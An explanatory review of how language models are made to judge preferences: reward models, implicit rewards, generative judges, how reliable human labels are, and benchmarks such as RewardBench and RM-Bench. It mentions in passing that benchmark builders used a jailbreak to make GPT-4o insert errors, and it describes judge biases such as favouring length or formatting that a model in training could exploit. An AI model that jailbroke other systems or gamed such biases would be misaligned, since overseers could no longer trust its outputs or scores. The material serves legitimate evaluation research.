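# Reward-modelling accuracy: measuring how well language models judge preferences, and whether judging keeps pace with generating

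## How a language model is made to judge preferences

Reward-modelling accuracy measures how well a language model judges text. The model receives a prompt with two candidate responses and picks the better one. Its choice counts as correct when it matches a reference label, which may come from people, a checkable answer or a stronger model. Accuracy is the share of comparisons the model gets right. Much of the interest in this figure is in whether models that write better responses are also better at telling good responses from bad.

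### Preference pairs

Language models are made to judge preferences using preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled better ("chosen") and one labelled worse ("rejected"). *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from a test set that uses the same kind of labels. One prompt lists the angles of a triangle as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. The chosen response calls it acute and scalene, while a rejected one claims that 80° is more than 90° and calls it obtuse. Another prompt asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The chosen response declines and the rejected ones comply. Anyone can check the triangle answer, but the tattoo gun label depends on a view of what an assistant should do. A model trained to a more permissive policy would be marked wrong on that prompt without having misread anything.

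Many preference pairs come from people choosing between two responses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two responses at every turn. The workers picked the more helpful one. In a separate "red-teaming" task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The first round produced about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm. Workers also rated how strong each preference was, but the researchers used these ratings only to discard the weakest preferences and labelled the rest the same way regardless of strength.

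A model can also do the labelling. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model write two responses to a harmful prompt, then asked a model, in a multiple-choice question, which response better fit a given written principle. The answers became the harmlessness labels, while people still supplied the helpfulness labels.

### What the verdicts are for

Judging matters mainly because other parts of AI development depend on it. In reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, the model in training writes a response, a judge scores it, and the training step makes high-scoring responses more likely. Any systematic error in the judge's scores therefore carries over into the model's behaviour. Developers also use judges to grade finished models on open-ended tasks, which have no answer key. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N responses and the system keeps the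 one the judge ranks highest.

Current projects often combine these uses. In *MatrixReward* (2026), a general model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, supplied the reward for training a smaller one, Qwen3-8B, on 2,560 queries with eight responses to each. The same Qwen3.6 model then graded the results on four benchmarks of open-ended writing. Using one model for both jobs is convenient, but it weakens the evidence, because the trained model can learn the judge's quirks through the reward and then receive higher grades for them. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) separated these jobs. One judge filtered training samples, a second supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, and a panel of three models graded the final systems by majority vote. The reward judge was not on the panel, and the researchers measured the panel's agreement with human labels before relying on it.

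*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese laboratory's current model series, describes a formal mathematics pipeline in which the model writes candidate solutions in ordinary language and selects among them by checking its own work. An agent then uses the surviving solutions as guidance while it writes a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. A bad verdict does little harm here because the Lean checker catches false proofs, a safeguard that most uses of a judge lack.

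### The scalar reward model and the Bradley-Terry formula

There are three common ways to make a language model judge preferences. The conventional one has the model output a score instead of text. In the design described in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), the network reads the prompt and the response, and an added layer produces a single number, the score *r*, at the last token (the last word-piece). *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) expresses *r* as a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal representation of the text. To compare two responses, one scores each separately and takes the one with the higher score.

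Training needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives the probability that people prefer response A to response B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ = r(A) − r(B).

Equal scores give a predicted preference of 50%, while differences of 1, 2 and 3 give 73%, 88% and 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))) over all pairs. This penalty is 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, 0.69 when the scores are level, and 2.13 when the chosen response trails by 2, so the pairs that the model has in the wrong order account for most of the adjustment.

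The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and the training gives no basis for comparing scores across prompts. The formula also assumes that each response has a single level of quality, so no set of scores can reproduce people's choices if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

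In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the Anthropic team tested the predicted percentages by sorting held-out pairs by score difference and checking how often the worker had chosen the higher-scoring response. Models trained on helpfulness alone followed the Bradley-Terry curve closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident, meaning they were right somewhat more often than their scores implied.

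### The implicit reward of a preference-tuned model

A model can carry a reward function without any added layer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed this while looking for a simpler way to train on preference pairs. They began from the standard goal: earn a high reward, but pay a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the same model before preference training. A constant β sets the size of the penalty. For any reward function r, the best possible model under this goal has a known form:

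π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to response y after prompt x, π_ref is the same probability under the reference model, and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β × log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β × log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) is infeasible because it means summing over every possible response. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the Z(x) term cancels. This leaves β times the log-ratio for each response. Suppose β is 0.1, and preference training has raised the log-probability of response A by 6 relative to the reference model and lowered that of response B by 4. The rewards are then 0.6 for A and −0.4 for B. The difference is 1, which gives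 a 73% predicted probability that A is preferred.

The implicit reward depends on how much training changed a response's probability. A response that is very improbable under both models can still win if training made it more probable, so the response with the higher implicit reward is not always the one the model is more likely to write.

*RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, scored preference-tuned models by their implicit rewards alongside purpose-built reward models, and found that the preference-tuned models generalized less well to existing preference datasets. Razin and colleagues later trained both kinds of reward model from the same starting models on the same data. The implicit version depended more on the particular words in a response, and its accuracy fell more when the researchers paraphrased or translated the text. It did as well or better when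 they switched the test to mathematics and code. A low score from an implicit reward may therefore reflect how the preference was extracted from the model as much as any shortcoming in the model itself.

### Generative judges

The third way is to use a generative judge, a language model that receives the prompt, one or more responses and some instructions, and gives its verdict in text, with or without reasoning first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge rates one response, typically from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two. Either format can include a reference answer, which helps on factual questions that the judge might otherwise get wrong. The prompts in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) already followed this pattern, with instructions to act as an impartial judge,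 explain the verdict, and only then give a rating in a fixed format that a program could read.

A judge can also pick from several responses at once. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts on every generative model and reported whichever worked better for that model. One prompt showed four responses together and asked for the best, and the other asked for a separate rating of each. When rating, judges tended to give the same number to several of the four responses. Showing the responses side by side avoids most ties but introduces position bias, a tendency to prefer a response because of where it appears in the prompt.

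Researchers can take a judge's verdict from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, instead of from the answer it produces. Razin and colleagues describe a variant that asks the model whether a response is good and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward. Bai and colleagues used the probabilities of the multiple-choice answers. They found that letting larger models reason first helped considerably, and that averaging over five samples of reasoning helped a little more. Because format, reasoning and averaging all affect the result, an accuracy figure for a generative judge describes both the model and the procedure used.

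General models now appear in the same tests as specialised ones. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4 alongside models that other teams trained specifically to judge, using one prompt for all of them. This may put the specialised models at a disadvantage, since they lose the prompts their makers designed for them. Kili Technology, a vendor, reports on its blog that DeepSeek-V4's training has replaced scalar reward models with a generative one for tasks that are hard to verify. The blog is weak evidence, but the claim fits the general direction of the field.

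### Accuracy and its chance levels

The output of all three methods can be compared with a label. Razin and colleagues define accuracy in terms of scores. Each pair counts as 1 if the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one, ½ if the scores are equal, and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the average over all pairs. A judge that gets 70 out of 100 pairs right, ties on 10 and gets 20 wrong has an accuracy of 75%.

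When ties count as half a win, a judge that gives every response 7 out of 10 scores 50%, the same as random guessing, which is right because its ratings contain no information about which response is better. Ai2 counted a win only when the chosen response scored strictly higher, so the same judge would score zero. The difference hardly matters for scalar reward models, whose scores almost never tie, but it can matter a good deal for generative judges that use a ten-point scale.

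With one good response among four, guessing gives 25%. Malik and colleagues chose this format partly to leave more room between chance and the best models' scores. They extended the rule for ties, so a two-way tie for first place earns ½, a three-way tie ⅓ and a four-way tie ¼. Scores from this format are not directly comparable with scores from pairs. A judge that puts the right response above any single wrong one 80% of the time would find the best of four in only 51% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) if its three verdicts were independent. Real verdicts on the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together, so the true figure would usually be higher, but a drop from 80% on a benchmark of pairs to 60% on a best-of-four benchmark may come entirely from the change of format.

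Accuracy also does not measure how far apart two scores are, so a correct ranking counts the same whether the preferred response leads by 0.01 or by 5. This makes accuracy better suited to best-of-N selection, where only the order matters, than to reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward matters too.

### How judging became a measured capability

The tests date back to the end of 2021, when Askell and colleagues wrote about fifty comparisons each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and a further group for other behaviour, about two hundred in all. The models had not been trained as judges. The researchers scored each response by how much more probable the question made it, log[P(response | question) / P(response)], because a plain probability works badly when responses differ greatly in length. Larger models did somewhat better, even without prompting towards good behaviour.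 The paper also contains an early form of the idea that judging and generating are linked. Askell and colleagues expected the results of reinforcement learning to improve roughly in proportion to the skill of the preference model, because recognising good behaviour and achieving it should be closely related. However, this prediction is about using one model to train another, so it leaves open whether a single model is equally good at judging and generating.

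By April 2022 Anthropic's trained preference models reached 86% on these comparisons, against a mean of 75% that another team had reported for people. The worst mistake reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* was on a question about how American presidential elections work. The preference model strongly favoured a fluent, detailed response that was wrong on several points, including the number of electors, over a better one that admitted ignorance and suggested a web search.

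In December 2022 Bai and colleagues reported that models scored well over 90% on the original set, by then 221 comparisons. They wrote 217 harder ones, mostly subtle cases of harmlessness, and used all 438 to test both preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels and ordinary language models answering multiple-choice questions. The preference models did better, but the gap narrowed as the models got larger, and Bai and colleagues expected ordinary language models above 52 billion parameters to catch up.

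Developers began to report how well their new general models judge. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives an accuracy of 87.0% on RewardBench, between the best tested versions of GPT-4o (86.7%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (88.7%). A majority vote over six verdicts raised this to 89.6%. These models have since been superseded, so their scores show how the measurement developed rather than what current models can do. DeepSeek used the model's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions during its training. Self-feedback has since gone further, and in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) the model in training also writes the marking criteria for its own next round.

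### Four readings of "judges as well as it generates"

When a model supplies its own feedback, it matters whether it judges as well as it generates, but scores for the two abilities can't be compared directly because they are in different units. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 87.0 for judging on RewardBench and 85.5 for writing on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended prompts. The RewardBench score is the percentage of labelled pairs the model judges correctly, and random guessing would score about 50. The Arena-Hard score is a win rate against an older model, GPT-4-0314, as judged by another GPT-4 model, and it would be higher against a weaker opponent. The generation score also depends on the benchmark, with DeepSeek-V3 scoring 70.0 on AlpacaEval 2.0, another writing benchmark, and 39.2 on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition.

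In an extreme case of this mismatch, Razin and colleagues trained a small model to tell Hamiltonian cycles (closed routes that visit every point in a graph exactly once) from other orderings of the points. Its implicit reward was higher for the right response in 99.3% of new pairs, but the model could not write a single correct cycle. It would be odd to say that it judges 99.3 points better than it generates, because guessing would score 50% at judging and almost nothing at generating.

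Whoever builds the test also decides how difficult the pairs are, as the step from 221 easy comparisons to 438 mixed ones shows. The difficulty depends on the writer of the responses too. Anthropic's preference models became less accurate when both responses in a pair had high scores, partly because such responses lie closer together. A judge's accuracy can therefore fall as the responses it compares improve, even if the judge has not become worse.

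Researchers can test narrower claims, at least four of which go by the same name. One is that, across a population of models, better generators rank higher as judges. Researchers can check this by ranking a set of models by generation ability and by judging accuracy, then measuring how far the two rankings agree. The two abilities don't need a common unit, since the test uses only ranks or correlations. DeepSeek-V3 scores higher than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AlpacaEval 2.0 (70.0 to 52.0) but slightly lower on RewardBench without voting. This pair doesn't fit the claim, but two models are too few to settle whether it holds.

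Another claim is that a given model judges most accurately on the questions it can answer itself. To test this, one sorts the questions by whether the model solves them and compares its judging accuracy in the two groups. For example, a model might judge 90% of pairs correctly on the questions it solves and 60% on the rest. Every model could show this pattern even if the ranking of models as judges were unrelated to their ranking as writers.

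A more practical reading is that the model can pick out the better of its own samples. The selection gain measures this as the difference in quality between the response a model selects from its own samples and a single sample. If one attempt is right 40% of the time and the model's pick from eight attempts is right 55% of the time, the gain is 15 points. The task differs from a benchmark of labelled pairs because all the candidates come from the same model and may share the same mistake. The gain also depends on variety among the samples, since even a perfect judge can't improve on a single sample when all eight are equally good.

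Under the last reading, the model only has to endorse the responses it wrote. Testing this requires no reference labels, but it doesn't measure correctness, since a model that approves all of its wrong answers passes. Such agreement can even make it harder to select the best response, because a model that gives full marks to each of its eight attempts agrees with itself perfectly but has no way to choose between them.

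## How far human labels can be trusted

A judge's measured accuracy depends partly on the human labels it is scored against, and people who compare the same two responses often disagree about which is better.

### How often people agree

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 model, on human preferences. About 40 contractors, chosen partly through a screening test, ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the test and whose rankings were not used in training, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening does not seem to have increased agreement. Labellers could mark ties, and OpenAI dropped tied pairs before training.

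Measured agreement between people can depend heavily on how ties are counted. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to 80 open-ended questions (the MT-Bench set). On the opening questions, two people agreed 81% of the time when both named a winner, but only 63% of the time when ties counted as a third verdict. Guessing would give 50% and 33%. The vote counts imply that when at least one of two people called a tie, both did so only about a quarter of the time. The 81% therefore leaves out many disagreements about whether either answer was better.

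Chatbot Arena, the other source of votes in that paper, is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. Each visitor votes on their own conversation, so the votes can't be used to measure how often people agree with each other. GPT-4, acting as a judge, agreed with the visitor 87% of the time when ties were excluded and 64% when they were included.

Reported agreement is higher in later datasets, partly because their makers discard the annotations that disagree most before measuring it. *HelpSteer2* (2024), from Nvidia, used up to five annotators per sample and measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the researchers kept only the three annotations closest to each other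 and the vendor reviewed the work.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 preference pairs. More than 6,400 annotators took part, including people with science degrees for the science questions and software engineers for the code. Three to five annotators compared each pair on a six-point scale, which ran from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better", with no option for a tie. The researchers kept the three closest verdicts and averaged them. If the average rounded to zero, they counted the pair as a tie and kept it in the dataset, but excluded it from the reward models' training data.

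This procedure can turn a split vote into a unanimous one. If three annotators prefer response A and two prefer response B, all with the same strength, the procedure keeps the three closest verdicts, all for A, and the pair enters the dataset with perfect agreement. The 0.890 covers only the labels that were kept, so it doesn't mean that 89% of people agreed.

### What random errors do to a score

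Label errors lower a good judge's score even when the judge has done nothing wrong. Suppose a fraction *e* of the labels is wrong at random, and the judge picks the truly better response with probability *a*. The judge matches the label when both are right, which happens with probability a(1 − e), and also when both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)e, because a pair has only one wrong answer. Adding the two gives

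measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

With a = 0.90 and e = 0.25, the measured accuracy is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. On the same labels, a perfect judge would score 0.75, and a judge with a true accuracy of 0.80 would score 0.65. The judges stay in the same order, but the gap between the 0.90 and 0.80 judges shrinks from ten points to five. In general, label noise multiplies gaps by 1 − 2e, and a benchmark needs at least four times as many pairs to detect a gap half the size.

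When two people disagree, only one of them is wrong, so the error rate differs from the disagreement rate. If both err independently at rate e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². The 72.6% agreement for InstructGPT implies an error rate of about 16%, and the 81% for MT-Bench implies about 11%. With an error rate of 25%, two people would agree only 62.5% of the time.

On MT-Bench's opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time when ties were excluded, more often than people agreed with each other. By the same arithmetic, if individual labels are 89% accurate, GPT-4 would need a true accuracy of about 94% to reach that figure, which would make it better than the typical labeller. There are two reasons to doubt this. The comparison leaves out pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the responses swapped places, and these pairs were probably harder. The calculation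 also assumes that GPT-4's mistakes are independent of people's.

Even without a common bias, judges and labellers tend to make errors on the same pairs, because some pairs are harder than others. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% when the two models being compared were similar in quality to nearly 100% when one was far better. Suppose the judge is perfect on half the pairs and 5% of their labels are wrong, while on the other half the judge is 80% accurate and 45% of the labels are wrong. The judge's average accuracy is still 0.90 and the average label error rate is still 0.25, but the judge now scores 0.74, instead of the 0.70 it would score if both rates were the same on every pair. Correcting a benchmark score with one average error rate would therefore overstate the judge's accuracy.

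### Errors that labellers share

The formula fails more seriously when labellers make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose 25% of the labels are wrong, always because people preferred the worse response for its length. A judge with the same bias has a true accuracy of 75% but matches every label and scores 100%, so the benchmark ranks it above a perfect judge, which scores 75%. Collecting more votes would not help, since every new labeller would make the same mistake, and because the labellers would all agree, their agreement rate would not reveal the problem.

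Less extreme cases fall between these. A judge with a true accuracy of 90% would score 85% on such labels if all its errors fell on pairs that people also got wrong, and 65% if none did. The 70% from the formula applies if the judge's errors are independent of people's errors.

AI judges can have this weakness. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the researchers padded 23 answers without adding information, by rephrasing the items of a list and putting the rephrased items before the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. All three models are now old, so the figures mainly show that the bias can be large.

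It is hard to tell how much style influences human labels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) had annotators explain their choices in writing, then used a language model to sort the explanations. Only 5.9% of the explanations mentioned style, although earlier studies had found that it influences both people and AI judges. The researchers attribute the low figure to their instructions, which told annotators to concentrate on substance. They may be right, but annotators can only report the influences they notice. Someone who prefers a response because it is longer might sincerely describe it as more complete.

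Instructions can also give labellers a shared bias. OpenAI told its InstructGPT labellers to reward humility about what a model knows, and later suspected that this was partly why the model hedged on simple questions. The labellers were following their guidelines, so measuring how often they agreed would not have revealed a problem.

### A benchmark built on consensus

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) went further than most in removing doubtful labels. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: making images from text, editing images, writing text interleaved with images, and reasoning about images. For the first three tasks, nine AI models judged each candidate pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped any pair on which at least 90% of these verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point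 scale. The researchers removed pairs with widely spread ratings, averages close to the midpoint or a tied vote, which left about half. The annotators agreed 95.6% of the time on the pairs that were kept.

In the headline comparison, people score above 90%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading judges of the time, score 66–75%. Gemini 3 Pro, which came out later, reached 74–80%. The selection of pairs widened the gap, because dropping pairs that people found close raises human agreement and dropping pairs that AI judges found easy lowers the judges' scores. The gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of pairs.

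The filtering makes random label error an unlikely explanation for the judges' wrong judgments. Agreement of 95.6% would imply that individual annotators err about 2% of the time, and that a majority of three errs even less often. These estimates are somewhat optimistic because the researchers selected the pairs for agreement. Even so, GPT-5's average of 72% must be close to its real rate of agreement with settled human opinion on these pairs.

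The reasoning task uses different labels, for which the better response must reach the known correct answer and all three annotators must find its reasoning free of major errors. These labels expose a bias towards images in GPT-5's judgements. It chose correctly 88% of the time when the better response contained an image and the worse one was text only, but only 39% of the time, worse than guessing, when the text-only response was better. If the labels had come from people with the same bias, some of those mistakes would have counted as correct.

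### When the right answer depends on the person

Two people may disagree because one missed a mistake, or because one wants a short answer and the other a thorough one. In the second case, neither label is wrong. If the disagreement comes from random slips, the majority becomes steadily more reliable as more people vote. But if 60% of readers prefer the short answer, more votes only measure that share more precisely, and a judge that always sides with the majority will still pick the answer that 40% of readers like less.

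The MT-Bench researchers collected a little evidence on how often disagreements reflect mistakes rather than differences in preference. When a labeller disagreed with GPT-4, they showed the labeller GPT-4's verdict. Labellers called it reasonable in 75% of cases but were willing to change their own choice in only 34%. Some of the changes presumably corrected oversights, though a fluent explanation can also talk people out of a sound choice. Many labellers who kept their choice seem to have accepted that a reasonable judge could prefer the other response.

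*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether judges can adjust to what a particular user wants. Each of the benchmark's 1,097 instances starts from one task and four responses that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Language models then wrote a prompt for each response that was meant to make it the only suitable one. In an instance about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal response goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one goes with a request to explain the term at a safety workshop for teenagers. Two paraphrases of every prompt bring the total to 13,164.

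In this design, each response is right for its own prompt and wrong for the other three, so a judge that ranks the four responses the same way whatever the prompt asks for scores exactly 25%. The best of 24 reward models picked the right response 49.27% of the time. On pairs, where such a judge would score 50%, the best score was 69.97%. The models do respond to what the user asks for, but even the best one picks a wrong response from the four about half the time.

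Label errors may explain some of the shortfall. Language models wrote the prompts and responses in *RMGAP* and did most of the quality control, while people inspected a random 20% of the instances. *RMGAP* also includes the preference in the prompt, so it tests whether a judge applies a stated requirement. It doesn't test how judges perform when users leave their preferences unstated.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested that case with 2,830 questions from a dataset that records what each person wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to meet those wishes and another to avoid them. The judges normally saw only the question and the two responses. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, with 75.94% in its best of the three subject areas. When it was also given the person's list of wishes, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%.

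The jump suggests that the judges had fallen short mostly because they lacked information. Gemini 3 Flash had an advantage, since it had written the responses from the same lists, but the result would be hard to explain if the labels were mostly noise. Supplying a person's past posts instead of the lists generally made the judges less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often passed the original level, when a separate model first turned the posts into a list of likely wishes.

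Judges given no information about the user still scored around 70%, well above chance. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal wishes and things that nearly everyone likes, such as clear structure. Human raters also gave the rejected responses between 0.3 and 0.7 points less than the preferred ones, on a five-point scale, for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. Some of the judges' success may therefore come from judging general quality, in which case they are worse at guessing personal taste than their scores suggest.

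### Votes, strong preferences and answer keys

Majority voting works well against mistakes that labellers make independently. If each label is wrong 25% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 16% of the time and a majority of five 10%. A judge with a true accuracy of 90% would then score 78% against majorities of three and 82% against majorities of five, instead of 70% against single labels. Voting doesn't correct a bias that labellers share, and where tastes differ, the larger group's taste is recorded as the correct answer. If a benchmark published the vote split along with the winner, readers could at least see which pairs were contested.

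Keeping only clear preferences reduces random error much faster. With the same 25% error rate, three labellers all agree on 44% of pairs, and under 4% of those labels are wrong. *RubricRM* (2026) applies a strict version of this to GenAI-Bench, a test of image generation, by keeping only the pairs on which three experts agree with each other and with the original label. This filtering removes close pairs, which matter a good deal in practice because best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning both compare several responses from one model, and these are often similar. Even on the filtered pairs of Hu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro chose the better generated image 79.7% of the time when the two came from different models and 70.4% when they came from the same one.

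The strength of a preference also depends on who is rating. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators from one vendor mostly rated one response "better", while those from another, who handled the multilingual pairs, tended to give ratings close to a tie. The multilingual prompts may have been easier, or the vendors may have trained their annotators differently. Either way, keeping only strong preferences would remove far more of the multilingual pairs than of the others.

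Labels based on checkable correctness avoid most of these problems. If only one of two responses reaches the right answer to a mathematics problem, the label does not depend on anyone's taste or favour the longer response. JudgeBench and part of PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) use such labels. These labels do not cover qualities that have no answer key, including tone, tact and most of what makes advice or fiction good. They also do not distinguish between two correct responses, even when one explains the answer much better.

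A judge can agree with a correct label for the wrong reason. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that in some of RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the chosen response puts its answer in a box, while the rejected one puts it after the heading "# Answer". A judge could learn to prefer the boxed answer without doing any mathematics.

A judge choosing between only two options can also be right by luck, whatever the source of the label. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges' written reasons with those of human annotators. They found flawed reasons behind 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. On mathematics problems, where a lucky answer is much less likely, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning. The judging figures may be too high, because the method counts reasons as flawed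 when they differ too much from the annotator's, and a judge and an annotator can have different valid reasons for the same verdict.

Correctness labels are also better for comparing judging with generating, because the same answer key can grade both a model's own solution to a question and its verdicts on other solutions to that question. Preference labels apply only to the responses that people compared, so any new response needs a new judgment. If another language model makes that judgment, its errors also affect the measure of generation ability.

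## What benchmarks with labelled responses show

Most published figures for judging accuracy come from a few public test sets. These sets differ in where their labels come from and in what, besides quality, distinguishes good responses from bad ones. On a badly made pair, a judge can pick the better response just by noticing which one is longer or which model wrote it.

### RewardBench, the first common test

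Ai2 released RewardBench in March 2024 with 2,985 preference pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, many of them from older tests. The pairs include chat answers from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, working code paired with buggy code, and safety prompts that a model should or should not refuse (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*).

The benchmark is now of little use for comparing the best open reward models, which scored about 95% on it by 2025. Early benchmarks of this kind often paired a better response written by a strong model with a worse one written by a weak model. This saved money, but it let a judge pick the better response by recognising the strong model's style.

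### RM-Bench: correctness crossed with style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a reward model scoring a false sentence above a correct one. The model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false. A longer version of the false sentence, with a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66.

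RM-Bench tests for this systematically, with 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong response, so a judge can't tell them apart by which model wrote them. For chat prompts, the researchers used a jailbreak to make GPT-4o insert factual errors, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and used answer keys and unit tests to find one correct and one incorrect response. For prompts that a model should refuse, however, a different, uncensored model wrote the harmful responses.

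GPT-4o then rewrote each response so that it had a short version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Each of the three right versions is compared with each of the three wrong ones, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right response has the more elaborate style in three comparisons ("easy"), the same style as the wrong one in three ("normal"), and the less elaborate style in three ("hard").

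A judge that always preferred the more elaborate response, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100% on easy comparisons, 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones, averaging 50%. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best reward models of 2024, averaged 70.1% but scored only 46.6% on hard comparisons, which implies an average of about 82% on the easy and normal ones. A judge that ignored style and scored 70% on all three would have about the same average, so the gap between easy and hard scores is a better measure of style bias than the average.

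The style test is also much harder in some subjects than in others. Correct chat responses average 40 tokens in the short version and 351 in the detailed plain-text version. For code, the averages are 503 and 628, so length is much less likely to mislead a judge that favours longer responses.

Scores have since risen. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 82.6% for a newer reward model with 8 billion parameters. The benchmark is still in use, for example in *AdaJudge* (2026).

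### PPE and JudgeBench

Frick and colleagues built PPE, which has two halves with different kinds of label. The human-preference half contains 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, made by 6,120 people in more than 121 languages. Accuracy excludes comparisons that people called a tie. The researchers can collect a new set whenever the old one becomes stale, but each label is one person's vote, so the labels are noisy. In a 2025 comparison by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 67.7% on this half, and their own 8-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3 scored 70.6%.

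The correctness half uses 2,555 prompts from five established tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. One of four models answered each prompt 32 times, and an answer key or program marked every response. This half generally excludes prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were right. The pairwise test uses five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong response from the same model. Judges therefore see real model mistakes, as they would in best-of-N selection.

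In 2024 the best judge on this half, a reward model called Athene-RM-70B, averaged 69%, and Claude 3.5 scored 68%. No judge scored above 63% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A "naive verbosity" baseline, which judges by length, scored 46% overall but only 31% on the coding problems. If that baseline picks the longer response and ties in length are rare, picking the shorter one would score about 69% on coding, so a judge could score in the high sixties there without being able to read code. Only one of the 15 real judges did better than that 69%.

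*JudgeBench* (2024) also pairs one right answer with one wrong one, but uses harder questions. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, describes 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, which each judge sees in both orders to counter position bias. GPT-4o often did little better than guessing, and reward models scored between 59% and 64%. With 350 pairs, sampling error alone is about five points either way, so these scores are high enough to show that the reward models beat chance but too close together to rank them. By 2025 Liu, Zeng and colleagues had reached 73.4%.

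### RewardBench 2, step by step

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 in 2025 to be harder than its predecessor and to avoid reusing questions from other tests. About 70% of its prompts are unpublished messages that people sent to a chatbot and agreed to share. They sorted the prompts by subject, checked that none appeared in twenty widely used tests of language models, and cut about 3,000 candidates to 1,865. They collected responses from 20 models and some that people wrote.

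The prompts fall into six domains, and the method for producing bad responses differs in each. For factuality (475 prompts), the researchers mixed ordinary mistakes with subtle errors that models were told to insert. One rejected answer about cricket includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus". Two language models checked the labels, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the models disagreed. For mathematics (183 prompts), the researchers used the most common answer among many samples as a provisional answer key, and people then checked every item. For safety (450 prompts), each item compares one refusal with three responses that comply with a harmful request.

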